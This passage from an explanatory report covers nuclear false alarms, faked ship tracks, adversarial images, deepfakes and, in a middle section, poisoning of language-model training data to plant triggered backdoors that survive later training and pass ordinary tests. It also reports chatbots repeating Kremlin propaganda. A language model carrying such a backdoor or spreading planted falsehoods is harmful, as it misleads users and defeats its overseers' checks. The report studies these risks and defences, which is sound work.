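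Petrov expected an American attack to be massive, and decided that nobody would start a war with five missiles. He was also suspicious because the warning had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks so easily. Other specialists told him they had registered no missiles, but the instructions were to rely on the computer. Ground radars could not yet have confirmed or ruled out an attack, because they could detect a missile only about 15 minutes before it arrived, and the flight takes around 30. Petrov reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds of being right at 50-50. He waited, and after 23 minutes nothing had happened.

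It is unclear how far up the chain of command the alarm went. Forden and colleagues think the computers may have sent it automatically to the General Staff, which seems to have been calling Petrov for information. The BBC's article is probably wrong that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if he had confirmed the attack. At least three levels of command stood between the satellite bunker and any decision to act. Soviet forces also planned to absorb a first strike before retaliating, so even if the top commanders had believed the alarm, they would probably have readied their forces and waited for nuclear explosions.

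Petrov still made a good decision under great pressure, and it stopped a false alarm from gaining support at a very tense time. But his reasoning would fail if a real attack began with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, the kind of attack Lowther and McGiffin feared.

### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

Under an American rule called dual phenomenology, satellites and radars should both confirm an attack. Sunlight on a cloud can trigger a false alarm from an infrared satellite but not from a radar, which detects radio waves reflected by solid objects. Radars produce other false alarms. In 1960 one in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported an attack. On 3 October 1979 a West Coast radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, according to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The radar had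 detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit, with no burning engine for a satellite to detect.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a second sensor helps. Suppose the chance of an attack in some short period is 1 in 100,000. A detector always catches a real attack, but also gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods without one. The probability that an alarm is real is the chance of a real alarm divided by the chance of any alarm:

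0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

In 100 million such periods, there would be 1,000 attacks and about 100,000 false alarms. About 99 of every 100 alarms would be false, even though the detector is right 99.9 percent of the time when nothing is happening. If a second detector of the same quality made its mistakes independently, both would give a false alarm together only once in a million periods, or about 100 times in all. Real attacks would then account for 1,000 of about 1,100 double alarms, or 91 percent.

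The chance rises from 1 to 91 percent only if the detectors' mistakes are independent. Suppose one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, and one in ten of each detector's false alarms comes from a flaw in the model that affects both at once. The number of false double alarms would rise from 100 to about 10,000, and the chance that a double alarm was real would fall to about 9 percent. If all the false alarms came from such a flaw, the second detector would add no information and the chance would be 1 percent again.

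False data caused missile warnings in 1979 and 1980 without any AI. The satellites and radars supplied correct data, but it went through NORAD's computers and communications equipment, where a single fault could produce false warnings of any kind of missile. Officers could tell the warnings were false because some sensor data reached them by a separate path. The separation was incomplete, since the northern radars that tracked land-based missiles sent their data only to NORAD.

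The answer also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the same detector raises it to about 50 percent. Leaders who are already afraid have some reason to take the same signal more seriously, but if their fear is exaggerated, they will greatly overestimate the chance that the attack is real.

Requiring two sensors to agree also raises the chance of missing a real attack. If each sensor independently misses one real attack in ten, a rule that both must sound the alarm will miss 19 in 100. Waiting for radar confirmation takes several of the few minutes a president has to decide.

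### What AI could add to early warning

AI is well suited to some of a warning centre's work. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Each of those readings looked a little like an attack but wasn't one. Forden and colleagues noted that Russia, too, had by 2000 collected more than fifteen years of data on natural events that can cause false satellite warnings. A model trained on such records might learn that a bright spot near the equinox, with the sun directly behind the target, is probably a cloud.

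A model could also compare every screen with the original sensor data many times a second. The president might not have to be woken if the model found the cause of a false alarm within the first minute, and would have longer to think if it confirmed a real attack sooner.

Judging by the 1980 alarm, AI could save less time than it appears to. The officers worked out within minutes that the data were false, and spent most of the half hour on procedures. Faster analysis would not have helped much unless the rules about who could end an alert had also changed.

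A more basic difficulty, as with automated launch, is the lack of data from real nuclear missile attacks. Test launches show what a single missile looks like, and in 1980 the American satellites already compared new signals with earlier Soviet launches. But a model meant to recognise a mass attack would have to be trained on simulations, and the false data of November 1979 came from a simulation of one. A model trained on similar scenarios and shown only NORAD's display would probably have reported an attack with high confidence. The officers rejected the warning because they could also see the satellite and radar data.

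A low error rate over years of peacetime also cannot show how a model would behave in a crisis. Submarines would leave port in unusual numbers, and both sides might be jamming radars or firing conventional missiles. A satellite might have stopped working, or an enemy might be feeding false signals to the sensors. Even in peacetime, the Soviet satellites failed in their first year of service, under a rare alignment of the sun that their designers had not foreseen.

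A person who checks an AI's conclusion would help only if they have something to check it against. Podvig's main lesson from June 1980 is that a human in the loop guarantees very little, because the operators gave great weight to random numbers on a screen even though they had sensor data that contradicted them. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. In 1980, SAC could phone NORAD and get a useful answer, but a call would settle nothing if NORAD's staff didn't know how the AI had reached its conclusion. Petrov did overrule a computer warning marked with the highest reliability, but he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that anyone else on duty would have raised the alarm.

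AI is probably safest as an extra check that looks for reasons to doubt an alarm, while officers still see the data from each sensor directly. A mistake by such a model could not cause a false alarm, but it could persuade people to dismiss a real attack. Brown had the same worry about repeated false alarms in 1980, and told Carter he was determined that they should not cause a real alarm to be ignored.

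### How much the lack of a disaster proves

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war during these incidents, and that "the total system worked properly" because people corrected the machines. But the GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

The fact that no war followed is weak evidence for either view. If each of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980 had carried a one in ten chance of war, there would still have been a 66 percent chance of avoiding war in all four. Even if each had carried a 50 percent chance of war, the chance of avoiding it would have been one in sixteen. The record is also biased, because if one of the alarms had led to a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it.

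The false alarms are better judged by how many safeguards remained when each one stopped. By this measure, the American system did fairly well. No alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference, the level that includes the president, and a launch would have needed a presidential order and all the steps after it. Anyone who claims the world was minutes from destruction in 1979 has to explain how all those later steps would also have failed.

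But the later steps might have been weaker on a different day. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that a false alarm during a severe crisis or a Soviet missile test could have been much more dangerous. The second possibility was plausible. On 15 March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one appeared to reach the United States, which led to one of the four conferences. If the chip had failed that morning, the satellites would have been reporting real launches while the screens showed hundreds more, and officers could not have dismissed the numbers on the grounds that the sensors showed nothing. Sagan also thought that officials learned too little from the alarms because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual rather than the design of the command system.

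Nobody can calculate how often such a coincidence was likely to happen. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but NORAD had not kept records of this before June 1980.

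## False data aimed at a rival's sensors, ship trackers and AI models

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were accidents, but somebody could feed a government false data on purpose. In 2020 and 2021 an unknown party put fake warships on ship-tracking maps, and some appeared to be NATO ships entering Russian waters.

### Warships that were never there

Large ships use a radio system called AIS (automatic identification system) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed to avoid collisions. Shore antennas and satellites receive the broadcasts, and public websites show the ships on maps. Warships don't have to broadcast, but many do near ports and in busy shipping lanes.

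In February 2021 the ship-tracking system AIS showed nine Swedish naval vessels apparently on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona. The Swedish navy told a newspaper that the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who normally monitors fishing vessels, then examined the full AIS messages, which contain much more than a ship's position. According to Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, the false messages shared a pattern that real ones lacked. An automated search for this pattern found nearly 100 American and European naval vessels with suspicious tracks between August 2020 and July 2021.

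Bergman compared some of the tracks with European Space Agency satellite images of the same places at the same times. For 15 vessels from seven countries, the images showed no ship where the track had placed one. When the same vessels broadcast normal tracks, the images did show them. One false track placed the *Bruce C. Heezen*, a 100-metre American survey ship, in the North Sea, where the satellite had detected two much smaller fishing trawlers but no survey ship. The track then showed it entering the Baltic four days before it really appeared off Virginia, much too far away to reach in that time. Another set of tracks placed the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships off Ireland when they were in port elsewhere.

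The other tracks remain suspected fakes, often because no satellite passed over at the right moment to check them. One showed an American destroyer four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters near Kaliningrad. The confirmed and suspected fakes showed 11 warships from NATO and its allies entering Russian waters or the disputed waters around Crimea. Wired's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021) gives a slightly higher total for all warships with faked tracks: over 100, from at least 14 European countries, Russia and the United States.

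In June 2021, false AIS ship-tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa for the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed both still in port. A few days later the *Defender* sailed through waters that Russia claims off Crimea, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. The *Defender* was broadcasting its true position at the time. Bergman pointed out that if it had not been, a false track could have shown it closer to shore or making threatening manoeuvres.

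Nobody has explained publicly how the false tracks got into the system. Only shore antennas reported them, and some of those antennas were too far away to have received a real ship's signal. A receiver in Poland, for example, reported a position near Kiel, more than 300 miles away, although such antennas typically have a range of about 60 miles. This suggests that somebody inserted the data into the networks that collect ships' broadcasts. Organisers of virtual sailing races had already added imaginary yachts this way, probably without meaning any harm, so inserting false tracks doesn't require AI.

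It is also unclear who faked the tracks. Wired reported that they had enough in common to suggest a single perpetrator. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer, said in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *AIS Spoofing in Contested Waters* (2021) that they fitted a pattern of Russian disinformation, though he couldn't be certain. He sounded less sure in a radio interview, KENW's *More Than 100 Falsified Ship Locations Cause Confusion At Sea* (2021), because some Russian ships had false tracks too. He said Russia might have faked those to avoid suspicion, or a third party might have faked them all. A Danish naval analyst quoted by Euronews (2021) suspected that the *Defender*'s fake voyage was a warning to the Royal Navy.

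The tracks probably didn't deceive the Russian navy, which could check its own waters with radar and knew that warships usually turn AIS off on active duty. They were more likely to deceive journalists, politicians and the public. Global Fishing Watch warned that such tracks could serve as a justification for attacking a ship, which would help a government that already wanted a confrontation.

### Fabricated satellite images and altered inputs

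Satellite images exposed the fake ships because they were an independent source, but satellite images can be faked too. Image generators can add missile launchers to a photograph of a field or remove aircraft from a runway. In 2021 geographers at the University of Washington used AI to create satellite images of a Tacoma neighbourhood made to look like Seattle or Beijing.

Publishing a fake image is much easier than getting it into a rival's intelligence files. The United States, Russia and China have their own satellites, so a forger would have to break into the networks that receive and store the images. Governments without such satellites and news organisations depend more on images from others, including companies and allies.

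Another method is to change the object or scene being photographed, so that a computer misreads a genuine image. An image classifier, a program that assigns labels such as "truck" or "missile launcher" to pictures, learns which patterns tend to go with each label. These may differ from the features a person would use, so a carefully designed change can make the classifier choose the wrong label even though the picture looks normal to a human. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. In 2017 a team at MIT 3D-printed a plastic turtle that a classifier identified as a rifle from almost every angle.

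It would be harder to do this to a military classifier, because the deceiver would know little about the program and the altered pattern would have to work at different heights, in different weather and at different times of day. A person who looked at the picture would still see a missile launcher. But intelligence agencies use classifiers because they have far more images than their analysts can look at, so an analyst may never open a picture that the program has labelled as harmless. Old-fashioned decoys, such as dummy launchers, can fool people as well as programs.

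### Planting text in a model's training data

Data poisoning means planting false or specially written material in the data an AI system learns from or draws its answers from. Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the public web, which almost anyone can add to. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

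In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended much more on the number of planted documents than on their percentage of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the phrase its trigger.

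A hundred planted documents were too few, but 250 worked in models of every size, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model to a task.

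Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, said it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

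Three studies from 2026 address some of these gaps. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful behaviour in models, then trained them into AI agents using only clean data. The behaviour survived, and larger models showed it on more of the test requests. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, showed it at least once in 32 attempts on 13 percent of the requests, and the largest, with 4 billion, did so on 93 percent. But the planted material made up a thousandth of the training text, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents contained.

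Training a model to be an assistant can weaken an opinion planted in its earlier training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) showed that text added by outsiders to ordinary web pages can get through the filters developers use to clean their data. They then trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before assistant training, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the planted side 19 percentage points more often than a model trained without the planted text. After assistant training, the difference was only 2.6 points. In the smallest model, it fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

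*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) complicates the finding that only the number of planted documents matters. Its researchers fine-tuned models to answer Michael in German. Adding enough clean data weakened the effect of 500 planted examples, but the effect of 1,500 remained strong even among 400,000 clean examples. One model trained on 15,000 planted examples and no clean data didn't learn the habit at all.

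These results suggest that a state would have trouble giving a rival's model a lasting false belief about, say, the size of its missile force. A hidden behaviour seems more likely to last, though the experiments differed in too many ways to be sure. It could also get past an air gap, because a defence ministry that installed a commercial model on a secret network would install any backdoor with it. But the attacker would have to guess years in advance what the ministry would use the model for and which words its inputs would contain, and could not see whether the backdoor had worked.

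### Chatbots and the Pravda network

Many chatbots search the web before answering, so they can repeat a false article published the same day without anyone changing the model. The Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, is the best-known suspected effort to exploit this. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that one American non-profit thought the network was probably aimed more at AI than at human readers.

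NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's claims in a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. Two later audits found more repetition than that study did. One, by the British think tank Demos, covered claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises its results. The other, *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), is by GDI, a group that monitors online disinformation.

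| Audit | What the testers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots, asked about false claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claims |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 416 answers from four chatbots to 13 questions, some broad and some very narrow | 5% supported false claims; 8% cited Pravda sites |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 answers from five models about claims from the sanctioned outlet | About 17% supported the claims; 31% used them without naming their origin; 52% rebutted them |
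| GDI, October 2026 | 128 answers from each of two models on contested claims, focusing on topics with little mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 71% (Mistral Large) repeated contested or false claims |

The results differ so much largely because the testers asked different questions. Alyukov and colleagues complained that NewsGuard had used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and had counted some answers even though they identified a claim as disinformation. In their own test, all 34 answers that cited a Pravda site responded to very specific questions that reliable news outlets had hardly covered. They blamed "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little except poor sources. GDI focused on such subjects, which probably explains its high figures.

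Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, argue that earlier audits asked too few questions and so exaggerated how often chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda. Their larger, automated audit found that leading chatbots were much less likely to do so. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. An ordinary user asking about the war in Ukraine therefore runs a fairly small risk of getting unchallenged propaganda.

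Governments keep the details of their nuclear forces secret, though, so the subject has many data voids. If somebody invented a story about a rival moving warheads to a particular base, a chatbot might find no reliable article contradicting it. An intelligence agency could check the story against its own satellites and intercepted messages, but a legislator or journalist usually could not.

### Who would gain from deceiving a nuclear rival

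The Nuclear Threat Initiative interviewed 32 experts about how AI and other new technologies could affect nuclear security. Several feared that an adversary could attack the information a president relies on, leading to "good decisions based on bad information". *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible aims of such a campaign: to provoke a mistaken nuclear retaliation, to make the president doubt reports of a real attack, or to make the president doubt that American forces could retaliate. The study reports the experts' worries and doesn't claim that they all agreed.

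A nuclear-armed state would have little reason to pursue the first aim, provoking a mistaken retaliation, because the retaliation would hit its own cities. The second aim, teaching the president to ignore warnings, makes sense only for a state that is planning an attack, and it is very risky because the president might believe the false alarm. The third aim, undermining the president's confidence in the American arsenal, is the most tempting, because a state that wanted to seize territory might hope that a president who doubted the arsenal would back down.

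States and companies more often use false data to hide. The BBC's *Russian naval ship 'disguised' itself while passing through English Channel* reported that the warship *Boikiy* had used a fake AIS identity, though the Royal Navy still followed it. Global Fishing Watch found that four oil tankers broadcast false tracks in February 2023 that placed them in the Black Sea when they were hundreds of miles away. A state may also exaggerate its strength to deter an attack, for example by displaying dummy missiles. Other fakes are meant for an audience at home. In 2023 false ship tracks drew a 65-kilometre letter Z, the Russian pro-war symbol, in the Black Sea, with ships apparently travelling at 102 knots. According to TradeWinds, Britain's defence ministry thought pro-Russian actors had probably done it to raise Russian morale.

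These deceptions could still frighten a rival by accident. A government that loses track of an enemy's submarines may fear that they are moving into position to attack, and one that mistakes dummy missiles for real ones may build more missiles of its own.

A third party could have a stronger motive to make one nuclear power think another was attacking it. A terrorist group might want the war itself, a weaker state might want two enemies to ruin each other, and a threatened government might want to draw a powerful ally into its conflict. But faking a missile attack would be very hard, since the third party would have to deceive satellites and radars at the same time. It could more easily fake a smaller provocation, such as a warship in forbidden waters, and hope that the two sides escalated by themselves.

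A third party could do harm even if its deception failed. A government that found false data in its warning network would probably suspect its main rival first, and might take the data as a sign of a coming attack. Finding out who was responsible can take a long time. Analysts identified the fake warship tracks within months but never established who had made them.

### Whether deception makes a first strike less likely

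Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that AI will favour deception. According to Shaw and colleagues, he predicts that putting false data into an enemy's systems will become easier than detecting it. Geist also thinks that Russia is already choosing weapons with this in mind. Lin and other analysts fear that AI will help a state find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons. If Geist is right, AI will also help the rival hide them, so an attacker could never be confident of success.

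An invented example shows how much decoys could help. Suppose a country has 20 mobile missile launchers, and an attacker with 50 warheads knows where they all are. If each warhead destroys one target, the attacker can destroy every launcher and have 30 warheads left. Suppose the country then adds 80 decoys that the attacker can't distinguish from the real launchers. The attacker can hit only half of the 100 targets, so on average ten real launchers survive. The chance of destroying all 20 is about one in 11 million.

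Uncertainty can also make leaders assume the worst. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a February 2025 workshop where thirty specialists discussed this. One concern was that a state might wrongly believe its rival had connected its early-warning system to an automated launch, which could lead to escalation in a crisis. Shaw and colleagues expect widespread deception to reduce confidence in nuclear deterrence as governments now practise it. An attacker might also respond to the 80 decoys by building 50 more warheads.

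False data about where weapons are gives a possible attacker a reason to wait, but false data about whether an attack has begun gives the defender a reason to hurry. Geist's argument is convincing about the first kind but offers little reassurance about the second, and a state that gets good at producing one kind will probably learn a lot about producing the other.

### How to catch false data

Bergman caught the fake warships by comparing their tracks with radar satellite images, which the forger didn't control. This works well if there is time, but the satellites cover any given place in Europe only about every other day, which is why so many of the tracks remain unconfirmed. Military satellites take images more often, but a president with a few minutes to decide can use only the sensors that are already observing the area.

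Checking where data came from can be faster. Humphreys suggested adding a digital signature to every AIS message. That would stop outsiders from inventing a voyage for somebody else's ship, but it would mean replacing hundreds of thousands of radios. It also wouldn't stop a tanker's crew from signing a false report of their own position.

AI developers could keep similar records for training data. Shaw and colleagues propose cryptographic records that show exactly which data went into a model. These would help developers find and remove a source they suspected was bad, though they wouldn't show whether a document was true. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anybody can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page saved at different times to see what strangers have added.

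Testing the finished model is harder, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears. The poisoned agents built by Hu and colleagues did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Anthropic still considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. A defence ministry that buys a commercial model may have to rely on the company for these inspections, since it may not be able to see the training data.

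The people who run nuclear forces may need protection as well as the machines. The physicist Shirley Ann Jackson, one of the experts the Nuclear Threat Initiative interviewed, proposed creating fake online identities that look like those of missile officers. If someone began sending tailored lies or threats to the fake identities, the military would learn that a campaign against the real officers had probably begun.

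Shaw and colleagues also describe a "multi-model rule" for early warning, under which several AI models would vote on whether an attack was under way. As with satellites and radars, the vote helps only if the models make their mistakes independently. Models from different companies may have learned from the same web pages, and Souly and colleagues found that the same number of planted documents worked on models of very different sizes. The vote would be more reliable if it included a program with fixed rules or an officer reading the radar data directly, since neither has to rely on text from the web.

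## Faked video, voices and documents in crises between states

Forgers can also deceive people directly, without tampering with a sensor or an AI model. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers posted a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their weapons. It was a deepfake, meaning video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to show something that never happened. The head sat oddly on the neck and the voice sounded wrong. Zelensky's government had warned two weeks earlier that such a fake was likely, and he rejected this one the same day in his own video.

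In May 2023 a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter. American share prices dipped for a few minutes and recovered after the local fire department said there had been no explosion. A few months earlier, Byman, Gao and colleagues had pointed out in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) that deceit has always been part of war, but that almost anyone in a conflict could now produce realistic audio and video of the enemy's leaders.

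The table compares these two fakes with later ones.

| Episode | The fake | Likely audience | Time to exposure | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky, March 2022 | Video of an order to surrender | Ukrainian soldiers and civilians | Hours | Zelensky denied it on video |
| Pentagon, May 2023 | Image of an explosion | Unclear; investors reacted | The same morning | The fire department denied it |
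| Senior US officials, 2025 | AI voice messages and texts | Ministers, politicians and officials' contacts | About three weeks for a fake Marco Rubio | The State Department and FBI issued warnings |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Video of a Pakistani spokesman admitting losses | Mostly the Indian public | About a day | Pakistan's foreign minister repeated another fake, a newspaper page |
| Iran war, 2026 | Videos of missile strikes, images of victims | The public worldwide | Often a few days | An Iranian embassy posted a fake image |
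| Russian campaign, disclosed October 2026 | "Leaked" documents, audio scripts, an official email | The public in Latin America | Months for the whole operation | Officials denied some of the claims |

The public videos were exposed as fakes faster than the private messages and documents. Thousands of people, including professionals, can examine a viral video, but a voice message to a foreign minister may have only one listener.

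### Deceiving a leader directly

A hoax phone call in 2008, made without AI, is probably the closest a faked message has come to starting a war between nuclear powers. On 28 November, while gunmen were still fighting in Mumbai, somebody phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. The caller claimed to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Pakistan's air force went on its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. A security official talked of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

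Zardari's staff had skipped the usual checks, which were to write down the caller's number and message, consult the foreign ministry and the high commission, and then call back. The impostor also tried to reach Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, but her officials ran their own checks and never put the call through. Rice phoned the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night, and he told her he had not spoken to Zardari. Calm returned about 24 hours after the hoax.

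Even then, confusion over who had made the call lasted for days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2008) reported that Pakistan's information minister insisted it had come from "a verified official phone number" at the Indian ministry. Leaked American cables described in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* show that an Indian official wrongly told US diplomats on 1 December that Mukherjee had made the call, then corrected herself two days later. The American ambassador suspected that she had drawn the wrong conclusion from talking points Mukherjee's office had prepared in case Zardari rang. A year later Dawn named the hoaxer as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who had reportedly used a mobile phone in his prison cell in Karachi.

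A cloned voice helps an impostor most against people who trust their ability to recognise a voice. It would have made little difference with staff who checked nothing, and calling back would have exposed it.

In mid-June 2025, somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state. The impostor sent AI-generated voice messages and texts to at least five people, including three foreign ministers, according to a cable quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the State Department warned all its embassies and consulates. Goldman (2025) found no public evidence that the messages had fooled anybody.

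These impostors seem to want secrets and money more than war. The FBI described a wider campaign, beginning in April 2025, in which the senders build rapport with officials or their contacts and then try to get into their personal accounts. By December, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) had traced similar activity back to 2023. To someone trying to cause a crisis, a stolen account would be more useful than a cloned voice, because false messages would come from the official's real address.

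Leaders also fall for fakes that nobody aimed at them. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, apparently believed an invented article in which an Israeli minister threatened a nuclear attack. Asif reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and Israel's defence ministry replied that the article was fiction. In 2025 Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised the air force in the Senate by citing a Daily Telegraph article that never existed, as Geo News confirmed in *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force*. Full Fact reported in *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* that the page was possibly made with AI. It was dated 10 May, the day of that year's ceasefire with India, so it can hardly have influenced the fighting, but neither Dar nor whoever prepared his speech caught the fake.

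### Inflaming a public that presses its leaders

A government may know that a story is false and still come under pressure from people who believe it. If voters think the enemy has bombed one of their cities, a leader who does not retaliate looks weak, and may be unable to disprove the story without revealing secret intelligence.

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. On 8 May, several Indian news outlets reported that Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, had admitted losing two fighter jets. The fact-checking site Alt News traced the video footage to a press conference the previous December, where the same journalists sat in the same order wearing the same clothes. The original voice had been replaced, almost certainly with an AI-generated one. The Times of India rewrote its story and other outlets deleted theirs. According to The News Minute's *Deepfakes,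 voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*, the video had already featured in prime-time television debates, and another deepfake soon showed Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat.

It isn't clear that these two fakes made escalation more likely. Indians who thought Pakistan had admitted its losses had less reason to demand further attacks, although Pakistan's generals might have wanted to prove them wrong. False reports of enemy attacks seem more dangerous. According to Newslaundry's *Fake pilots, fake missiles, fake news* (2025), Pakistan's state news agency invented a story that India had launched six ballistic missiles and that five had landed in the Indian city of Amritsar.

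*How social media lies fuelled a rush to war* lists false Indian reports that India had captured Lahore and the port of Karachi, and that a coup had removed Pakistan's army chief. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear planning, named conditions under which the country might use nuclear weapons, including the loss of a large part of its territory, economic strangulation and internal destabilisation. Together, the false reports came uncomfortably close to describing those conditions. Pakistan's commanders could see that Lahore had not fallen, but the frightened public had no way to tell for at least some hours.

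Much of the false material shared in recent conflicts was made without AI. An anchor on the Indian channel Aaj Tak presented footage of missiles as Indian strikes on Pakistan, but the video came from a 2023 report about Israeli strikes on Gaza, according to Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026). The Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought many more AI fakes. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reported that by 4 March a BBC journalist who specialises in debunking such fakes thought the war might already have set a record for them. But of 64 false posts about the war that a Bangladeshi newspaper logged in the first week, only 22 were made with AI and the rest relied on older methods, according to The Daily Star's *AI fakes and recycled footage fuel disinformation surge in US-Israel war*.

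Some of the people who posted fakes about the Iran war had no political aim. *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war* (Ward, 2026) describes individuals who post fakes to earn money from views, alongside states promoting their own versions of events. One viral clip of an attack on Tel Aviv came from a Facebook page that had clearly labelled it as AI-generated, according to SEE Check's *AI Videos and Images Do Not Show Real Scenes From the War*. The label disappeared as others reposted the clip.

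The Russian campaign in Latin America used a slower method. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts whose users had tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they had used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of the claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. The operators also said that in May they had posed as an education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Many Poles revile Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War.

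At least one Peruvian school did hold such an event. A Polish news site wrote about it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Although the email was fake, the event and the politician's anger were real, so a fact-checker checking only the Polish story would have found it accurate.

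Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated the operation five on a six-point impact scale, the highest rating it had ever given. The company also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minor part of the work.

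A quarrel over Bandera is far less serious than a nuclear crisis. Nobody has publicly shown that any of these fakes changed a government's decision about using force, and India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire while the false stories were still spreading. Public anger may influence governments too slowly to matter in a crisis that lasts days, but it has more time to do so when two countries spend months moving towards war.

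### Discrediting true information

Once people know that fakes are common, anyone can dismiss real evidence as fake. Two American law professors, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, called this the "liar's dividend".

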